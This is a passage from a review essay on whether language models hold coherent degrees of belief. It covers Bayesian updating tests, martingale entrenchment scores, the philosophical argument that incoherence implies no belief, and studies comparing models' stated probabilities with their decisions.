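Bayes' theorem determines how much a belief should change in response to evidence, which extends coherence to beliefs at different times. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with short texts. In one, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favorite author, who could be Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The theorem requires that

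change in ln(P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)) = ln(P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)).

Imran and colleagues calculated both sides from token probabilities, using separate runs of the model. Suppose the model gives the remark about social observers four times the probability when the speaker's favorite is Austen as when it is Shakespeare. If the odds of Austen against Shakespeare were 1 to 2 before the remark, they should be 2 to 1 after it. A model whose odds rise only to 1 to 1 has made half the required change in log-odds.

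The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the required and actual changes, calculated here over 6,460 comparisons. It was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen model with 15 billion parameters, and it rose steadily with model size. But every model changed its probabilities too little. For the smallest and largest models in each family, the changes were typically 30% to 48% of the required size.

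A model that always made exactly half the required change would still score a perfect 1. A high coefficient therefore means that stronger evidence moves the model more, but not that it moves the model by the right amount. Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because a measure of error would give a perfect score to a model that assigns every word the same probability. All the models they tested were fairly small and had no training as assistants. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the coefficient to stated beliefs and beliefs read from activations, in games where players infer hidden information.

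### Predictable changes of mind

Researchers can also test beliefs over time without calculating how strong the evidence is. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.6 chance of winning, and a poll is due tomorrow. She thinks the poll is equally likely to raise her credence to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4. Her credence will change by 0.2 either way, but its expected value tomorrow is still 0.6. If she expected it to be 0.7 on average, she should already have raised it to 0.7. The rule that the expected future credence equals the current one is called the martingale property.

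He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the property to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They measured a model's belief at successive points in its reasoning about many questions, then fitted the line

change in belief = M × current belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average rise by 0.05 more than one that starts at 0.3.

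When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper, and 0.103 for opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, but He and colleagues found no such link for predictions about the conference papers.

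A model can get a positive score by correcting overly cautious first answers, not only by being stubborn. Suppose it first gives 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 20% of the time. If reasoning moves these answers to 0.8 and 0.2, the score will be strongly positive even though the model has become more accurate. The link between high scores and poor forecasts suggests that such corrections aren't the main explanation for the forecasting results, but they could be part of it.

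It is also unclear whose beliefs the score measures. He et al. had another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimate a probability after each step. They told this judge to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score may partly reflect how the judge's opinion changed as it read. Two people who did the same task mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but they were also giving their own assessments.

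Random errors in reading a belief push the score down. If the judge reads 0.7 when the belief is really 0.6, the next reading will probably be lower, even if the belief hasn't changed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that a perfectly rational agent would have a score of

−σ²/(V + σ²),

where V is the variance of its beliefs and σ² the variance of the reading errors. If the standard deviations were 0.2 for the beliefs and 0.1 for the errors, the score would be −0.2 instead of 0. To remove this bias, Akke and colleagues use the reading from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the change being measured. For a simulated rational agent, this correction moved the score from −0.035 to 0.002. The same bias would have made the scores in the earlier study too low, so it can't explain why they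 were positive.

Akke and colleagues then studied five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they chose chemistry and biology experiments over several rounds and saw the results after each. Even after the correction, the scores were negative, which means the models overreacted to new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones.

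These findings are compatible with entrenchment, because He and colleagues studied models that were reasoning without looking for new evidence. A model's opinion could become too fixed during reasoning and still change too easily when the model receives new evidence.

A model's beliefs can drift even when the only new text is its own answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one conversation. On average, its probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Most of this drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues note that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it holds.

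### When changing one's mind is right

A model that never changed its answers would be stable in every sense, but it would also not respond to evidence. Dies and colleagues therefore advise against maximizing their stability score, since a false belief that no evidence could change would score well.

Reasoning can also justify a change in belief, even without new facts. For example, a model may work through a long calculation and discover that its first guess was wrong. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they deliberate. Researchers testing stability should therefore compare answers given after similar amounts of reasoning.

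Dies and colleagues suggest varying how relevant, reliable and strong the new information is, to separate justified changes from instability. Suppose a model gives the bridge a 0.8 chance of opening this year, then learns of an inspection report that is four times as likely if the bridge won't open as if it will. Its odds should fall from 4:1 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5. A model that stays at 0.8 after learning of the report has responded too little, while one that drops to 0.5 because a user asked "Are you sure?" has almost certainly responded too much.

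## Whether incoherence shows that a model has no belief

A model whose answers contradict each other may have an unstable belief, but it may also have no belief at all. The argument for the second conclusion runs as follows:

1. If a model has credences on some matter, they are at least roughly coherent.
2. The elicited probabilities express whatever credences the model has.
3. The elicited probabilities are far from coherent.
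4. Therefore, the model has no credences on the matter.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but each of them is open to doubt.

Incoherence is also different from having no opinion. Dragonevskiy suggests letting models answer with a range. A model that knows little about an event might give it a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 and its negation 0.2 to 0.8. These ranges are coherent because they contain values that add up to 1, such as 0.5 and 0.5. If the model gave 0.6 to 0.7 for both, these narrower ranges would be incoherent, because even the lowest values add up to 1.2. A model that has to give a single number can't express this difference. If it has no opinion, it may give arbitrary numbers, which tend to conflict.

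### Incoherent believers

Human incoherence is the obvious objection to the claim that believers must be coherent. None of the college students in the 2001 study of weather estimates gave coherent answers, but nobody would conclude that they had no opinions about the weather. *Probability and Human Rationality* (1995), a philosophy dissertation, treats coherence as an ideal that people can approach but not reach. It models degrees of belief that can be incoherent and defines what it means for them to become more coherent. On this view, someone who breaks the rules of probability still has credences, though imperfect ones.

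A defender of the argument can reply that belief requires some minimum of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis required coherence before crediting anyone with beliefs. In their example, a model gives very different answers to "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", which makes it hard to say what the model believes about the two numbers. Their own standard is that people are coherent enough for the idea of belief to be useful, and the more coherent a model is, the more sense it makes to describe it as having beliefs too.

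Davidson's requirement applies to a whole system of beliefs, most of which have to fit together. A person with sensible opinions about most things could meet it and still contradict herself about stock returns. The reply is therefore stronger when a model contradicts itself on almost every subject than when it does so on only one.

It is also unclear how rational an agent must be to have beliefs at all. Decision theorists often infer a person's credences from her choices, using theorems that assume she always picks the option with the highest expected value to her. Neth (2023) proves a theorem with weaker assumptions in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, which can measure the credences of people who are only partly rational. The minimum may therefore be well below perfect rationality, although Neth's theorem still assumes some.

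Zynda (2000) points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that choices may not even reveal whether someone's degrees of belief are coherent. Suppose one person has degrees of belief of 0.7 in an event and 0.3 in its negation, and will pay up to 70 and 30 cents for bets that pay a dollar. Another has degrees of belief of 0.49 and 0.09, but takes their square roots before deciding what to pay. The two will make the same choices, although the second person's degrees of belief add up to 0.58 instead of 1. We can rule out the second description only by assuming a standard rule for turning beliefs into choices.

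Requiring that a model's answers predict each other is a better minimum requirement for belief than a fixed limit on their distance from coherence. Suppose that one model's probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 1.3, and that another model picks every probability at random between 0 and 1. The random probabilities miss a total of 1 by a third on average, so the two models look about equally incoherent. But if the first model gives an event 0.8, we can predict that it will give the negation 0.5, whereas we can't predict the second model's answer about the negation from its answer about the event. The first model could easily have a belief that it expresses on the wrong scale.

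### Credences that the answers don't show

Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. Changing only the method of reading out a model's probabilities can greatly change how coherent they are. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation were almost as incoherent as random numbers, while the probabilities it stated in words were much closer to coherence. Someone who used only the first-token probabilities might conclude that Qwen had no credences about these statements, when the incoherence could come from the readout method.

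Sampling can also turn coherent probabilities into incoherent ones. Suppose that one of three candidates must win, and that a model asked about each in turn at temperature 1 has a 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 chance of answering "yes". A researcher who asked each question many times would find that the frequencies of "yes" add up to about 1, as coherence requires. At temperature 0.5, the chances would become 0.500, 0.155 and 0.059, which add up to 0.71.

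Keeling and Street raise the same concern about top-p sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, the model would never answer "yes" for the second or third candidate, because the probability of "no" alone exceeds the threshold. The candidates' probabilities would then add up to 0.5. The user chooses the temperature and the threshold, so contradictions that come from these settings aren't evidence of what the model believes. Keeling and Street recommend sampling from all tokens.

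A model may also have interpreted the question differently, for example by taking "win" to mean leading the first round of an election. Or it may have coherent credences but distort them in a regular way when it reports them, as in the Bayesian Sampler example.

Anyone can claim that coherent credences lie behind a model's conflicting answers, so the claim needs evidence. Researchers could provide good evidence by working out a correction on some questions and showing that it makes the answers to other questions coherent. If every question needs a different correction, the hidden credences don't explain the answers.

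### How far is too far

Even with a perfect readout, we would still have to decide how much incoherence counts as "far from coherent". Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model in the stock test, had an average arbitrage profit of 0.199. A model that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would have a profit of 0.25, because its probabilities for the four basic ranges would add up to 2. Mistral did only slightly better, so it is a plausible example of a model without credences about the stocks.

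However, the choice of events can reverse the result. If Andrews and Sarkar had tested only events and their complements, the model that always answers 0.5 would have been perfectly coherent.

Small changes to the prompt can also affect coherence. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts for the next day were significantly more coherent when the introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two. It is hard to believe that the model had a credence about the next day's return in only one of these cases.

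A contradiction among many answers also doesn't show which credences are missing. In the running example, a model gave 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for "A or B". The contradiction shows that no single probability distribution produced all three answers, but the model may have had definite credences about A and B and guessed at the combination.

### Coherence without belief

Coherent answers don't show that a model has beliefs either. Suppose a programmer assigns probabilities that sum to 1 to the four ranges of a stock's return, adds them in different combinations to get the probabilities of the other ten events, and stores all 14 numbers in a table. A program that looks up its answers in the table will be perfectly coherent, but few people would say that it believes anything about the stock.

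Trained models can end up in a similar state. Dragonevskiy found that the penalty for arbitrage could make a model's answers uninformative in two ways. The model could give 0.5 to everything, or it could give extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but no longer related to the truth. The models from these runs did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons.

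Finding a coherent signal inside a model is not enough to show that the signal represents the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it could instead represent what most Westerners believe, or what is true in some imagined world. For example, a signal that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories would be coherent, marking "Holmes lives on Baker Street" as true and its negation as false. Accuracy is not enough either. Keeling and Street note that a probe could predict which statements are true from a different attitude, such as a desire, if the model's desires happened to correlate with the truth.

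In these cases, the number doesn't seem to affect what the system does. A person's credence in rain, by contrast, affects whether she takes an umbrella. Two recent studies therefore compare language models' probabilities with their decisions.

### Probabilities and decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it is the belief a model bases its decisions on.

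A model's stated probability should reflect all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 have the disease, but only 10 of the other 60 do, the disease is three times as common among the patients the model diagnosed, even though it gave all 100 the same probability. The model must have used some information in its diagnoses that the 0.3 left out.

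The probability should also guide action. As it rises, the model should shift toward decisions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

Neither condition requires knowing the model's preferences or assumes that it always picks the best option. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the model behaves indistinguishably from a roughly rational decision maker whose credences are the stated probabilities. If either fails, no such decision maker could have behaved that way.

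One study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. The tasks used real records on heart disease and diabetes, and cases of fever and crying in children invented using an expert's statistical models. For each of 200 cases per task, the model gave the probability of the condition in one session. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

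In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information missing from the stated probabilities, according to a statistical test. To measure how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error of the predictions. If the stated probability reported the model's belief perfectly, the reduction would be about zero.

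| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% |

Eight of the 16 reductions were clearly above zero, including all four for heart disease. In nine combinations, decisions clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, and only one, Llama on fever, clearly violated this requirement. The stated probabilities were therefore related to the models' decisions, but incomplete.

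Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities were coherent. They asked for the probability of a disease, its probability given each possible value of another fact about the patient, and the probability of each value. The answers usually conflicted much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well on this one. Yamin and colleagues had expected this, because a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that don't obey all the rules of probability. If they are right, a model's incoherence on related questions leaves open whether its probabilities express real beliefs.

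Failing the decision tests isn't evidence that a model has no belief, either. When its decisions contain extra information about who is ill, the model seems to have more information than it reported. Random errors in the stated number or different reasoning in the two sessions could produce the same result. Passing doesn't prove that a belief exists. A system that picked both its probabilities and its decisions at random would meet the information condition, because its decisions would contain no information about the patients. It would fail the other condition, but a sophisticated deceiver could meet both. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the reported belief than to proving it.

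### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for errors in reporting by treating a belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They test whether these predictions succeed, but don't take a side on whether the view is correct.

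Smolin and Wilder's 500 cases in each field concerned whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment gave the higher result. Three of the 16 requests asked how probable the event was, and the other 13 asked for decisions. They estimated the hidden number from the three probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

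Smolin and Wilder measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions. For these models, the predictions also worked on kinds of decision and subjects that hadn't been used to fit the formulas. We would expect these results if one degree of belief lay behind all the answers, and they would be surprising if the answers were unrelated pieces of text.

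The study also shows how answers can conflict when they come from one belief. Twelve of the decisions formed sets of three that should have had the same answer. For example, a model had to decide:

- whether to screen a patient, if it should do so when the chance of disease is at least 33.3%;
- whether to accept a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise;
- whether to screen the patient, if missing a case is twice as costly as a false alarm.

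A risk-neutral decision maker should say yes to all three once the probability reaches one third. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to this. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet than to screen the patient, so their decisions contradicted each other. But in each version, these models became more likely to say yes as the same hidden number rose. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe even these models as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

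The results are limited as evidence about the argument from incoherence because each case concerned only one event. A model might have one hidden number for "A wins" and another for "A loses" that each predicted its decisions well but added up to 1.2, and the study would not detect this conflict.

The lookup table also remains a problem, because a program that stored a risk score for every patient and calculated all 16 answers from it would fit the predictions perfectly. An interpretationist could accept that the program has very limited beliefs, while a critic could take the example as a reason to reject interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all of their results and still deny that language models believe anything.

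### Understanding as resistance to arbitrage

Dragonevskiy gives coherence a much more central role by defining understanding in terms of it. A model understands a set of words to a certain degree if no bettor from a limited class can guarantee more than a small profit by betting against its answers to questions that use those words. The degree depends on how many related statements the bettor may combine and how much profit the definition allows. The bettor may also trade between versions of the same question, so a model that gives different probabilities in Russian and English loses money.

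Whether a bettor can exploit a model's incoherence depends on how many of its answers the bettor can combine. In an earlier example, a model gave 0.5 to each of three events and 0.1 to each pair of them happening together. A bettor who could combine only five of the six answers could not guarantee a profit, but one who could use all six would be sure of about 3.3 cents per dollar staked. The model therefore understands these events to one degree but not to a higher one. Dragonevskiy argues that people and machines can only understand by degrees, because checking a long list for full coherence takes too much computation.

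This approach gives separate verdicts on particular words instead of a single verdict on the model. Dragonevskiy concludes from Qwen2.5-7B's contradictions that the model understands "capital of" but not "higher than". The contradictions occurred on facts the model didn't know for certain, which gives some support to the idea that incoherence reveals missing beliefs.

Other results make that reading less convincing. The table shows the median guaranteed profit from negated and reworded statements, where 0.5 is the maximum.

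| Model | Capitals | Mountain heights | River lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.027 | 0.249 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.428 | 0.482 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.002 | 0.115 | 0.038 |

On this measure of understanding, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores perfectly for mountains and rivers, while the larger model from the same family scores very low. Dragonevskiy found that both models were close to certain about almost everything, and calls part of their apparent coherence "confident degeneration". The perfect scores could therefore come from confidence that has little to do with knowledge.

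SmolLM3-3B had worse coherence scores than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but behaved more like something with beliefs. It was much more confident about real subjects than about invented ones, where it had no way of knowing the answer. Dragonevskiy regards coherence as necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because someone who consistently believed in a flat earth would also be safe from any bets that guarantee a loss by logic alone.

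### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers who find a model far from coherent can use further tests to choose between three explanations. The model may have no belief, it may have several beliefs that depend on the context, or it may have one belief and report it badly. These explanations predict different results:

| Test | No belief | Several context-bound beliefs | One belief, badly reported |
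|---|---|---|---|
| Change the wording, format or language | Answers change unpredictably | Each context has its own coherent set of answers | Answers rank events in the same order but on a different scale |
| Predict decisions from stated probabilities | Little better than guessing | Accurate within a context, worse between contexts | Accurate in every context after correcting the scale |
| Apply a correction worked out on other questions | Answers still conflict | Answers still conflict between contexts | Answers become roughly coherent |

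The weaker models that Smolin and Wilder studied fit the last column fairly well, since one number predicted their decisions even when they used different scales for bets and screening. Context also mattered in the experiment with repeated reasoning, which used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Probabilities from one line of reasoning predicted decisions in another better than chance, but they usually predicted decisions in the same line better still. Each model seems to start every line of reasoning with the same beliefs, which then develop differently as it reasons.

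When a model answers differently depending on a question's format, that is another possible sign that its beliefs depend on context. For Qwen2.5-7B, trading between the Russian and English versions of a question guaranteed a profit above 0.25 on 13% of statements. Mountain heights may be a better example of a topic on which the model has no belief, because its answers were close to certain and still contradicted each other. But Dragonevskiy didn't test whether those answers guided any decisions, so this explanation is a guess.

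The tests could also show that a model really has conflicting credences, as people sometimes do. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.7 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of losing, in every wording and language. Suppose it also pays up to 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if she wins, and up to 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if she loses. Both probabilities guide its decisions, and no difference of context explains the conflict. We would most naturally say that the model has a belief about the election and that the belief is incoherent.
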